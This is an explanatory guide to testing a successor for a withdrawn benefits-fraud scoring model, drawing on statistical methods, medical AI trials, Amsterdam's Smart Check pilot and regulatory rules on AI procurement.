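Measuring a new model's error rate on claims like those the old system got wrong would show the benefits office whether averaged incomes still cause errors, but not whether clerks still stop payments too early, so each cause of the failure needs its own test. Before running a test, the office should write down which result would mean that the cause is still there, because a test that no successor could fail can't show that the cause is gone.

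### Matching tests to causes

| Failure cause | Test | Result that counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Target: the model predicts past investigators' suspicions | Compare its flags with outcomes that reviewers establish afresh | It flags honest people whom investigators had wrongly suspected |
| Data: yearly income divided by twelve | Score seasonal workers' claims using the office's own records | It flags honest seasonal workers more often than other honest claimants |
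| Threshold: 5,000 flags a year | Process a month of old claims at the planned cut-off | The number of flags guarantees many false accusations |
| Staff procedure: payment stops on the day of the flag | Have clerks handle test claims with the new software | A payment stops before the claimant could reply |

If the old system was trained to predict the wrong thing, the office needs to check its replacement against the true outcome. A new model trained on the old investigators' marks could match those marks 95% of the time and still flag the people the investigators had wrongly suspected. To test for this, the office can give a random sample of claims to reviewers who see neither the old marks nor the new scores. The reviewers work out from payslips and employers what each claimant was owed.

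Hospitals faced this problem with Epic's sepsis model, which the company rebuilt after outside criticism. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one critic objected that the first version defined sepsis by billing codes alone, calling this imprecise and not meaningful to patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the second version was trained on a clinical definition called Sepsis-3, and tests it against more than one definition. This is a sensible precaution because a model may do well only against the definition it was trained on.

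If the old failure came from bad data, the replacement needs a test on the buyer's own records. Outside studies of the first sepsis model found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. That looks like a real improvement, although the studies covered different patients. But performance still varied a lot between institutions, and most alerts were false alarms. The study recommends that hospitals test the model locally.

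If the old system failed because of a weak staff procedure, its replacement needs a trial in which staff use it. MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the usual procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray). In the other, AI helped radiologists spot cancers and determined whether one or two of them read the images. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that the AI-supported procedure detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual one. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Because radiologists worked with the AI, these figures reflect how they responded to it as well as how accurate it was.

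The benefits office could run a much smaller trial by giving clerks a few hundred test claims in the new software. The office should mix the test claims into ordinary work, because clerks will probably follow the rules more carefully if they know they are being watched.

### Counting corrected and new errors

The most useful test for a fault in the model or the data is often a paired comparison, which means running the old and new models on the same cases and counting where they differ. On the office's 2,000 saved claims, the new model corrected 100 of the old model's errors and introduced 60 new ones.

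Statisticians use McNemar's test to check whether such a difference could be luck. It uses only the 160 claims on which exactly one model was wrong, because the other 1,840 don't favour either model. If the models were equally good, each of the 160 would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The expected split is 80 to 80, with a standard deviation of half the square root of 160, or about 6.3. The actual count of 100 is 20 above that, or about 3.16 standard deviations. Squaring this gives the test result, which has a simple formula:

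(100 − 60)² / (100 + 60) = 1,600 / 160 = 10

If the two models were equally good, the result would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and reach 10 or more about once in 640 tries. The new model is therefore very probably better on claims like these. Testing both models on the same claims makes this evidence much stronger. The same error rates on two separate samples of 2,000 claims would give an equivalent result of only about 4.9, because one sample might have been harder.

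The formula is an approximation, and it is less accurate when the models differ on only a few claims. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) still recommends it or the mid-p test over the traditional exact test, which is too cautious.

A statistically significant improvement can still be unacceptable. Suppose the 2,000 claims include 150 from self-employed people, and the old model got ten of those wrong. If all 60 new errors and none of the corrections are in this group, the new model gets 70 wrong. The group's error rate rises from 7% to 47%, yet McNemar's test statistic for the whole sample is still 10. The test also treats all errors alike, so the result would be the same if the 100 corrections were frauds that the old model missed and the 60 new errors were false accusations.

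The office's sample has a larger share of difficult claims than its yearly workload, which can also reverse the result. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 claims in the sample are difficult, and the new model makes 70 fewer errors on those but 30 more on the other 1,800. It would make 40 fewer errors in the test. But if only 1% of the office's 100,000 yearly claims are difficult, it would make about 350 fewer errors on those and 1,650 more on the rest, or 1,300 more errors a year. The office can avoid this by calculating the error rate for each type of claim separately and weighting it by how common that type is in the yearly workload.

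Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) made a much larger paired comparison in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, running two versions of a commercial mammography model on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The model scores each examination from 1 to 10, where 10 means a high risk of cancer.

| Cancers | Scored 10 by the old version | Scored 10 by the new version | Gained | Lost |
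|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening (737) | 642 | 689 | 58 | 11 |
| Interval cancers (200) | 90 | 89 | 23 | 24 |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed after one screening has led to no cancer diagnosis and before the next. The update changed the result for 47 women with these cancers, although the totals, 90 and 89, were almost the same. The McNemar test statistic was 32 for the cancers found at screening and 0.02 for the interval cancers. The new version was therefore clearly better at recognising cancers that radiologists had found without it, but no better at recognising those they had not found. It also gave a score of 10 to 963 of the 3,071 false alarms that radiologists had raised, up from 774. A hospital that used a score of 10 as its cut-off would have to weigh those extra false alarms against the extra cancers detected.

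### New errors after an update

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong. The benefits office's rate is 3.3%.

Negative flips are common even when a vendor updates its own language model. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked each of three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 900 questions 50 times each. They counted a newer model as reliably worse on a question if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. They compared each pair of models on three sets of questions, and all nine comparisons showed both reliable gains and reliable losses. In the six where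 the newer model's average score rose, it did reliably worse on 4.4% to 8.3% of questions. On one set of hard maths problems, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 but did reliably worse on 6% of the problems.

Xu and Wu chose sets of questions that the models sometimes got wrong, so these percentages would probably be lower for easier work. Repeating each question matters more for a buyer than the percentages do, because with one answer per question, the statistical test could not have confirmed any of the 457 reliable changes. When Xu and Wu picked one answer at random for each model and question, 175 comparisons went from right to wrong, but only 87 of those were reliable losses. The other 115 of the 202 reliable losses did not show up in the single answers. A conventional scoring formula gives the same score each time, so the benefits office needs to run it only once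 per claim. If the successor is a language model whose answers vary, the office should run every claim many times.

Part of the loss may come from formatting. On a set of tasks with exact instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5, but only 0.04 points below when the marking tolerated differences in formatting. A clerk may not notice a formatting error, but a payment system that expects an exact code may reject or misread the answer. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found similar problems in a small manual check of Anthropic's Claude models, including one that wrote a program in the wrong language. Code from one model passed every test one day and failed one the next, and the paper presents this as a sign of unannounced changes by the vendor. Xu and Wu's results suggest another explanation, that the model's answers vary even when the vendor changes nothing.

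The number of new errors also depends on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined the effect of replacing an older model with a newer one while keeping the prompt unchanged. In nearly all model families, a prompt that made models follow a rigid series of steps led to more losses than an alternative prompt, perhaps because a change in one step can alter the final judgement. The study also found that reversing a successful upgrade can cause more losses than the upgrade did. The office's table shows the same pattern, since changing from the old model to the new one breaks 60 claims and changing back would break 100.

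Sheng and Lu found no warning sign that predicted negative flips for every task and every update. The flips were not simply the questions that were hardest for the old model. Their models were small and open, so they could examine internal signals that a customer of a hosted model would never see. The office therefore cannot save work by testing only the claims that seem most likely to flip. It has to include plenty of claims that the old model handled correctly, even the ones that looked easy.

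### The replay set

A replay set is a collection of recorded cases that the old system got wrong, kept to test its replacement. The benefits office could start with the 200 saved claims that its old model got wrong and add new failures as they appear. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the software company Tursio maintains a similar set of tests for moving its prompts to new language models. When other checks find a failure the set missed, Tursio adds to the set. Its first move to a new model took a couple of months, and this procedure cut the time to a couple of weeks.

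Medical researchers have built replay sets from interval cancers, which are diagnosed between routine screenings. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 women who were later diagnosed with one. They also checked whether the AI had marked the correct place, since a high score for a harmless spot elsewhere in the breast would be right only by chance. The office can likewise check why a successor cleared a seasonal worker's claim. If the reason was the worker's postcode, the clearance doesn't show that the successor can handle seasonal pay.

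Some old failures may be impossible to fix with the information in the record. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at 119 mammograms taken before interval cancers. Even with hindsight, they saw no abnormality in 82 of them. If the office's clerks find claims in the replay set whose records lack the information needed to decide them correctly, the office should mark those claims so that it doesn't blame a successor for failing on them.

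The way the office chooses a replay set makes almost any successor look good. The old model got every case in the set wrong, so a successor can't do worse. The new model gets 100 of the 200 right, but tossing a coin for each claim would do equally well. If the set contains only false accusations, a program that never flags anybody gets a perfect score. Even the old system can seem to improve if it is a language model. Suppose it judges certain claims correctly half the time, and the office saves the ones it got wrong on a particular day. If the office ran it again, it would get about half of those right.

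The remedy is to collect fresh cases of the same type without looking at how the old model did on them, then run both models. Suppose the office takes 500 recent claims from seasonal workers. The old model gets 150 wrong. The new one corrects 75 of those errors but makes 45 new ones, so it gets 120 wrong. That is a fifth fewer errors, though a test on only the 150 claims the old model got wrong would suggest the new model had cut errors by half.

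A vendor can also tune its product to cases it has seen. It might add a rule for each of the 200 claims without fixing the underlying weakness, or correct errors only for the kinds of seasonal work in the set. To detect this, the office can give the vendor half of the claims and hide the rest. If the product then gets 95 of the 100 visible claims right but only 55 of the hidden ones, the vendor has mostly tuned it to the visible claims.

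Hidden claims become less useful as a test the more they are reused. Suppose a vendor submits 20 versions that each have a 50% chance of getting any hidden claim right, and the office reports every score. If the versions' errors are independent, the best will score about 59 out of 100 by luck, and the vendor will offer that version. The office should limit the number of attempts and use new claims for the final test. It should also run the hidden claims on its own computers or have an independent tester do so, because a vendor that hosts the model can read whatever the office sends it.

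### How many cases a rare failure needs

A sample of 2,000 claims is too small to rule out some rare failures. Suppose the office changes its software so that a flag can't stop a payment until the claimant has had time to reply, and wants to show that the software breaks this rule for fewer than one flag in 1,000. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of no failures in n independent trials would be 0.999 to the power of n, which falls to 5% at just under 3,000 trials. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the office can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000.

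In general, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For example, *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* calculated that if none of its 1,250 patients had a liver problem after taking the painkiller, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000 with 95% confidence.

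The office issues 5,000 flags a year, so even a failure rate of one in 1,000 would mean five people a year losing their payments too early. Waiting for 3,000 real flags would take about 31 weeks, but the office can test this rule much faster with invented claims. If one trial fails, the office would need about 4,750 trials in total to support the same limit. If it then repairs the software, it must restart the count because the repaired software is a new version.

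A test result showing no failures is only as reliable as the search for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting that none occurred. If the office checks only whether the new software sent an order to stop payment, it will miss cases where a clerk stops the payment in another program.

The limit for a small group is also much weaker than the limit for everyone. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the rule of three works for subgroups, with the subgroup's size as the denominator. If 150 of the 3,000 trials involve seasonal workers and none of those fails, the upper limit for seasonal workers is 3/150, or 2%.

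The trials also have to be independent. Running 300 claims ten times each gives 3,000 results, but if a claim always succeeds or always fails, the office has really tested only 300 cases and can rule out only a rate above 1%. For groups of equal size, n results are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones, where m is the number of results from each claim and r is the correlation between them. If r is 0.5, the 3,000 results are worth about 545, and the upper limit is about one in 180. Real data often have this structure. The 117,709 examinations that Larsen and colleagues used came from only 47,840 women, so the researchers used a method that allowed for repeat visits when they calculated their margins of error. A sepsis model can also score the same patient many times during one stay, so thousands of predictions may come from far fewer patients.

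A correctly calculated limit on the failure rate may no longer hold when the population changes. Suppose a fault affects 2% of seasonal workers and nobody else. If the office tests in a month when they make up 1% of claimants, the overall failure rate is one in 5,000, and 3,000 trials have a 55% chance of all succeeding. In winter, when seasonal workers lose their jobs and make up 20% of claimants, the rate rises to four in 1,000, which is four times the limit the office would have calculated from 3,000 successes.

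### No worse than what?

A successor that costs less or causes fewer delays than the present arrangement may be acceptable even if it performs slightly worse. Medical researchers test for this by setting a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they would accept, before they see the results. The new treatment passes if the 95% confidence interval for the difference rules out a loss larger than the margin.

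MASAI used this method for interval cancers, which occurred in 1.55 of every 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 1.76 of every 1,000 in the other group. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The 20% margin required the upper end of that interval to be below 1.20, so the AI-supported procedure passed narrowly. The trial didn't prove that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes ratios above 1.

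The method needs a comparator that works. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) asks for robust evidence that the existing treatment is effective, because matching an ineffective drug doesn't show that a new one works. A failed predecessor is a poor comparator for the same reason. A successor that falsely accused 3,900 people a year would count as an improvement over a model that falsely accused 4,000. The office could instead compare the successor with experienced clerks working from correct monthly income figures, or with a fixed limit on false accusations.

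Careless testing also helps the product pass this kind of trial. The European Medicines Agency warns that a trial poor at detecting differences makes two treatments look more alike than they are. At the office, mistakes in the recorded outcomes or too many easy claims would have this effect. If a successor is 20 points less accurate for seasonal workers but they make up only 5% of the test, its overall accuracy falls by one point, which could fit within a two-point margin if the test is large enough.

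Small losses can also add up. If an office allows each new system to be two percentage points less accurate than the one it replaces, accuracy could fall from 90% to 84% after three replacements. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for medical AI in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. The updates alternated between losing 2.5 points of sensitivity (the share of ill patients the model detects) while gaining 1.25 points of specificity (the share of healthy people it clears), and the reverse. When a regulator compared each update only with the last approved version, both measures ended up significantly worse than at the start. Comparing each update with every earlier approved version kept the decline under control.

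How likely this is depends on how strictly the office applies the margin. If the whole confidence interval must stay within two points, a successor that is truly two points worse has only a 2.5% chance of passing. But if only the test score must be within two points, the chance is about half, and three such successors in a row would all pass about one time in eight. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) found that bio-creep was rare in simulated drug trials unless the comparator's effect changed between trials. AI vendors can propose updates far more often than drug companies can propose new drugs, so there are more chances for a bad one to pass.

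Comparing every update only with the original system also works poorly. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the updates improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and better. A regulator that compared each update only with the first version did worst, because it didn't protect the improvements made after that version. The office should therefore keep a working copy of the best system it has approved and test each new candidate against it, using newly collected claims so that vendors can't adapt to the old ones.

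### The shadow run

In a shadow run, an organisation tests the successor on live cases without letting its output affect anyone. Medical researchers often call this a silent trial. It can reveal problems that tests on saved cases miss, because the data arrive in their current form and from the people the organisation now serves.

*The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether a blockage is causing a swollen kidney in infants. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but only 0.50 on live cases. The researchers found that patient ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all shifted. After they corrected for this, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of live cases. If the hospital had relied on the development figure, doctors would have received predictions no better than chance.

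An eight-week shadow run at the benefits office would cover about 15,400 claims, and the new model would flag about 770 of them at the usual rate. The office would still have to find out which flags are right. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUC, but far fewer described checking the model's output against what was wrong with patients in that setting. The office should investigate random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged claims. If it checks only the claims that its interim arrangement also selected, it will learn little about people whom only the new model would flag.

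A shadow run can't show how staff will respond, because they never see the output. *High Time for Pathology AI* explains that a silent trial can test accuracy, speed and compatibility with local data, but can't directly establish whether the AI will save pathologists time. At the benefits office, a shadow run wouldn't reveal whether clerks would accept every flag without looking at the file, or start ignoring correct flags after seeing too many false alarms.

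It also can't show how claimants will respond, since nobody receives a letter. Some honest people who get one may give up their claim because they are frightened or don't understand what the office wants. If the office then records their silence as proof of fraud, each claim dropped this way will make the model appear more accurate.

The office therefore needs a small live trial after the shadow run. It could randomly assign some new claims to clerks who use the successor and the rest to clerks who use the interim arrangement, while continuing to pay everyone until an investigation ends. It should compare the decisions, the time they take and the number of people who drop their claims. It should also call some of the people who dropped their claims to ask why.

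MASAI shows how to check for harm before the final results are in. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an early safety analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was evidence that detection had not declined. Interval cancers took longer to count because they can appear up to two years after screening. The benefits office could likewise count stopped payments within days, but it won't have a reliable count of false accusations until the claimants' appeals are over.

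## Deciding whether the successor is good enough

The benefits office's evaluation is adequate only if it could have led the office to reject the successor. Some possible results must count as failure, those results must be likely if a cause of the old failure remains, and the office must be willing to act on them.

The office earlier estimated a 40% chance that a cause of the original failure remains in the successor. It assumed that its evaluation would catch 70% of successors with such a cause and wrongly fail 20% of sound ones. Of every 100 successors, 60 would then pass, and 12 of those would still have a cause. A pass therefore lowers the chance that a cause remains from 40% to 20%. If the evaluation passes every successor, a pass leaves the chance at 40%, however long the testing takes.

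### Conditions for an adequate evaluation

The office should write down what caused the old failure before it asks vendors for offers. Otherwise it will tend to accept the explanation in the most persuasive pitch and test for whatever fault that vendor has fixed. Some causes may be discovered later, and a written account could make people cling to an early mistake. The office can correct the account as long as it dates each change and never removes a cause just because a bidder failed the test for it.

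It should also fix the pass marks before anyone sees a result. Suppose the successor flags honest seasonal workers 1.5 times as often as other honest claimants. Managers who have already told the newspaper that a new system is coming may well decide that 1.5 is tolerable. If they set a limit of 1.2 in the spring, they will have to explain why they are exceeding it. An exception might be reasonable if an otherwise excellent successor scores 1.21, but a senior official should sign it and publish the reasons.

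The people who run the tests should not work for the vendor or be the managers who chose the old system. Those managers may prefer to blame the old model rather than their own quota of 5,000 flags. They still have to help, since outsiders won't know how the office handles a claim, but someone else should pick the cases and count the errors. Evaluators also need access to the system. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An audit of 9 algorithms used by the Dutch government* (2022) found that the National Office for Identity Data could not independently verify that its outsourced algorithm judged passport photographs correctly.

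The successor should be compared with human work and with having no system, as well as with the old model, because either might be better. By the office's earlier figures, the bad claims that the old model found each year were worth $5.2 million, and its false accusations did $5 million of harm. The remaining $200,000 would not have paid 25 investigators, so by those figures the office would have done better to stop looking for fraud. But more people might cheat if nobody checked, so the comparison should include an estimate of the extra fraud. If the law requires some checks, the office can compare the successor with the least checking that the law allows. Clerks are harder to compare because offices rarely record their mistakes, but reviewers can check a sample of their decisions too.

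Claimants should have a say before the office sets its pass marks, because they know about harms it doesn't count, such as valid claims that people drop out of fear. The office should answer their objections in writing and let them propose tests, but it doesn't need to give them a veto, which managers may fear they would use against any system. If claimants object to scoring people at all, testing can't settle the objection, and elected representatives should decide.

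The office should then start with a small live trial and a rule for stopping it. The trial will expose real people to an unproven system, but fewer than a full launch would. Suppose the successor handles half of the new claims and flags 20 a week, and the office will accept it if no more than half of its flags are wrong. The office could decide in advance to stop if investigators find more than 60 errors in the first 100 flags. A successor whose flags are wrong half the time has less than a 2% chance of exceeding that limit, compared with about 98% for one whose flags are wrong 70% of the time. The trial should also end the first time a payment stops before the claimant can reply, because the new software is supposed to make that impossible.

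### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam met several of these conditions when it built Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, and it later rejected the model. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The city gave the reporters several versions of the model.

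Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit people's homes. More than half of those investigations find nothing wrong. The city had once used a cruder tool, the Fraud Scorecard, which counted gender, parenthood and neighbourhood among its risk factors. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, which was meant to flag fewer people than the caseworkers did and find more real errors. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

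Smart Check scored each application on 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose a type of model whose scoring is fairly easy to understand and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

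To measure bias, the city compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. By that measure, the original model treated non-Dutch applicants worse, wrongly flagging 17.7% of them and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. But of the people it flagged, 33.3% of the non-Dutch and 39.6% of the Dutch did not warrant investigation, so by this second measure it treated the Dutch worse. Both results are possible because the model flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and only 35% of Dutch ones. The city preferred the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. That is a good reason, but another city could reasonably have chosen the second and judged the same model differently.

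The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the cases it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which few organisations do.

| Who or what chose the applications | Groups more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| Original model | Non-Dutch nationals (by 30%), people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as likely) and men (by 14%) |
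| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Western and non-Western nationals almost equal, but a wider gap between parents and others |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Women (by 22%), Dutch nationals and people with children |

The team reweighted the training data to correct the original model. They gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western ones among past cases that had deserved investigation, and did the opposite among cases that had not. This weakened the link the model had learned between a migration background and errors, and the gap almost vanished. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

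The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory group that included benefits recipients and their advocates, first heard of the plan in autumn 2021. The council's criticism led the city to use fewer variables and drop age. But in March 2022 the council called for the experiment to end, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have agreed. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave other groups, such as migrant women, worse off.

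In the pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 real applications in mid-2023, Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer. It was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and its bias had reversed.

Accounts of how the pilot worked conflict. The Pulitzer Center describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two directly. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register describes staff checking the model's flags and sometimes referring other applications themselves, which is not a separate screening either. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare Smart Check only with caseworkers' results from another period.

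The new bias against women might also have been partly luck. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean 98 wrongly flagged women and 80 men. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six. If the model had wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the same 22% difference would be unlikely to arise by chance. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating, which was a sound reason not to expand its use even without proof of discrimination.

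Some of the trouble was foreseeable. If more than half of the cases a model is trained on deserved investigation, it will tend to flag too many people in a population where few do. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low, which the city could easily have corrected, but the reversed bias has no equally simple fix.

### A successful evaluation or a costly detour

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. The team had wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. The city estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

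The pilot worked as an evaluation because the city had said what it wanted from Smart Check, collected evidence that could show whether it fell short, and gave up a project that its staff had spent years on. The €535,000 is less than three months of the savings the city had hoped for, so spending it to find out whether Smart Check worked was a reasonable gamble if that projection was credible. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, asked whether the money could have paid for staff to have more personal contact with residents. The city could not answer that from the pilot, which never compared Smart Check with this use of the money. Council members also heard about the project only in the month when the city planned to start the pilot, too late to suggest that comparison.

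The weakest part of Amsterdam's decision was what replaced Smart Check. The city went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. A return to human work is also a successor, but the city never required this one to pass the test that Smart Check failed. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the return to caseworkers "a bit like no decision". The city's executive had agreed the month before, in a letter to the local audit office, that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in algorithms (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023). By June 2025 the city had postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare process several times.

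The public record of the project is also misleading. The register now lists Smart Check as out of use, but a version of the entry last changed in September 2025 still contained the claim that the model could pick applications for investigation better than staff. Another city that relied on the entry might try the same idea without learning why Amsterdam gave it up.

### What official rules require

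US federal agencies must evaluate important AI systems, but no rule requires them to check a replacement for the fault that led to the earlier system's withdrawal. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that AI used to detect fraud in government services is high-impact.

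Before using such a system, an agency must test it, compare its expected benefits with existing processes and get the assessment reviewed by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. Afterwards, it must monitor the system, offer appeals where appropriate, reassess it after a significant modification, meaning one that makes earlier evaluations misleading, and stop using it if it doesn't comply. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace both this memorandum and its Biden-era predecessor to the same decade of advocacy, so the basic approach has survived a change of government.

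A new vendor's product counts as a new use. A careful agency would include the old failure in its risk assessment, but nothing requires it to. The comparison with existing processes can make a poor successor look good, because after a withdrawal the existing process is the interim arrangement. If the benefits office's clerks were choosing claims at random, almost any model would compare well with them.

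An agency in a hurry could also get around the rules by calling the successor system a pilot. The memorandum exempts pilots of "limited scale and duration" if the agency's chief AI officer approves, but gives no figures for either limit. Officials must still apply the minimum practices to pilots where practicable. The memorandum also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would probably not cover a formula like robodebt's or a set of simple rules that replaced a withdrawn model.

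In the EU, a buyer that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk AI system can take on the legal duties of its provider, as datalawgy explains in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The same can happen if the buyer puts its own name on the system, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), buyers generally can't substantially modify ready-made tools with a specific function. A high-risk system remains high-risk even if a human makes the final decision.

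The failure of an earlier system is not one of those triggers. If the benefits office were in Europe and bought a rival's product, it would not be modifying the old system, so the law would treat the purchase as unrelated to it. If the office repaired the old system instead, it might struggle to tell whether the repair counted as substantial. The EU's AI Office was still working on guidelines about this in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). Technical standards are also late. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

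American rules for medical devices offer a better model for fixing tests in advance. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer applying to sell an AI device can include a plan for future changes to it. The plan describes the changes, how the company will develop and validate them, and how it will assess their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the agency has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, though some other modifications still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that such guidance is not legally enforceable.

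The plan covers updates to one company's product, so it doesn't help a hospital that switches vendors. Manufacturers can still base a new device on one that had a serious recall. The benefits office would have to fill this gap itself in its call for offers.

### What testing before use can miss

Even a thorough evaluation can pass a successor that later fails. *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) studied 193 devices that the FDA approved between 2014 and 2023. These devices went through premarket approval, which is stricter than the 510(k) route and usually requires clinical trials. By July 2025, 68 (35.2%) had had a serious recall, and 20 had had at least one Class I recall. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that recalls came a median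 of 2.6 years after approval, while the main studies had followed patients for a median of six to nine months.

Most features known before approval had no significant association with recalls, but some did. Serious recalls were more common among devices that support or sustain life than among others (46.7% against 30.1%). Class I recalls were more common among heart and blood vessel devices than among others (16.2% against 4.3%), and among devices whose main study had no control group than among those with several groups studied at the same time (33.3% against 6.3%). Serious recalls were also more common when the FDA had required a further study after approval, probably because it requires such studies for devices it is already worried about.

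The other features may still matter, because 193 devices are too few to reveal moderate effects. If half of the devices shared a feature that raised the chance of a serious recall from 30% to 40%, a study of this size would usually miss it. Early testing may also still be useful, since the researchers attributed 71.7% of recalls to causes that arose before approval, most often in the design. But the type of device and the way its maker had studied it rarely showed which devices had these faults. For the benefits office, a vendor's certificates and general track record are similarly weak evidence, and a test for a specific cause is more useful.

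The evidence on AI devices is thinner. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), Ren, Fraser and Caiani found that 43 of 903 FDA-authorised devices had been recalled, after a median of 458 days. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had a recall rate 39% higher than those with published studies, but the margin of error runs from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that recalls mostly involved products without clinical validation and were concentrated soon after clearance. It suggests letting clearances lapse unless the company supplies confirming data. A buyer could copy this by approving a successor for one year and renewing only if the live results are good enough.

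### What to monitor after launch

Monitoring should begin with the harm that ended the predecessor. The benefits office needs to keep counting:

- false accusations and early stops to payments, for every group of claimants, including those that did well in the tests
- flags that arose from a known cause, such as an averaged income
- bad claims in a random sample that the successor did not flag
- flags that clerks overrule, and claims that people drop after a letter
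- changes to the model, the prompts, the cut-off or the records

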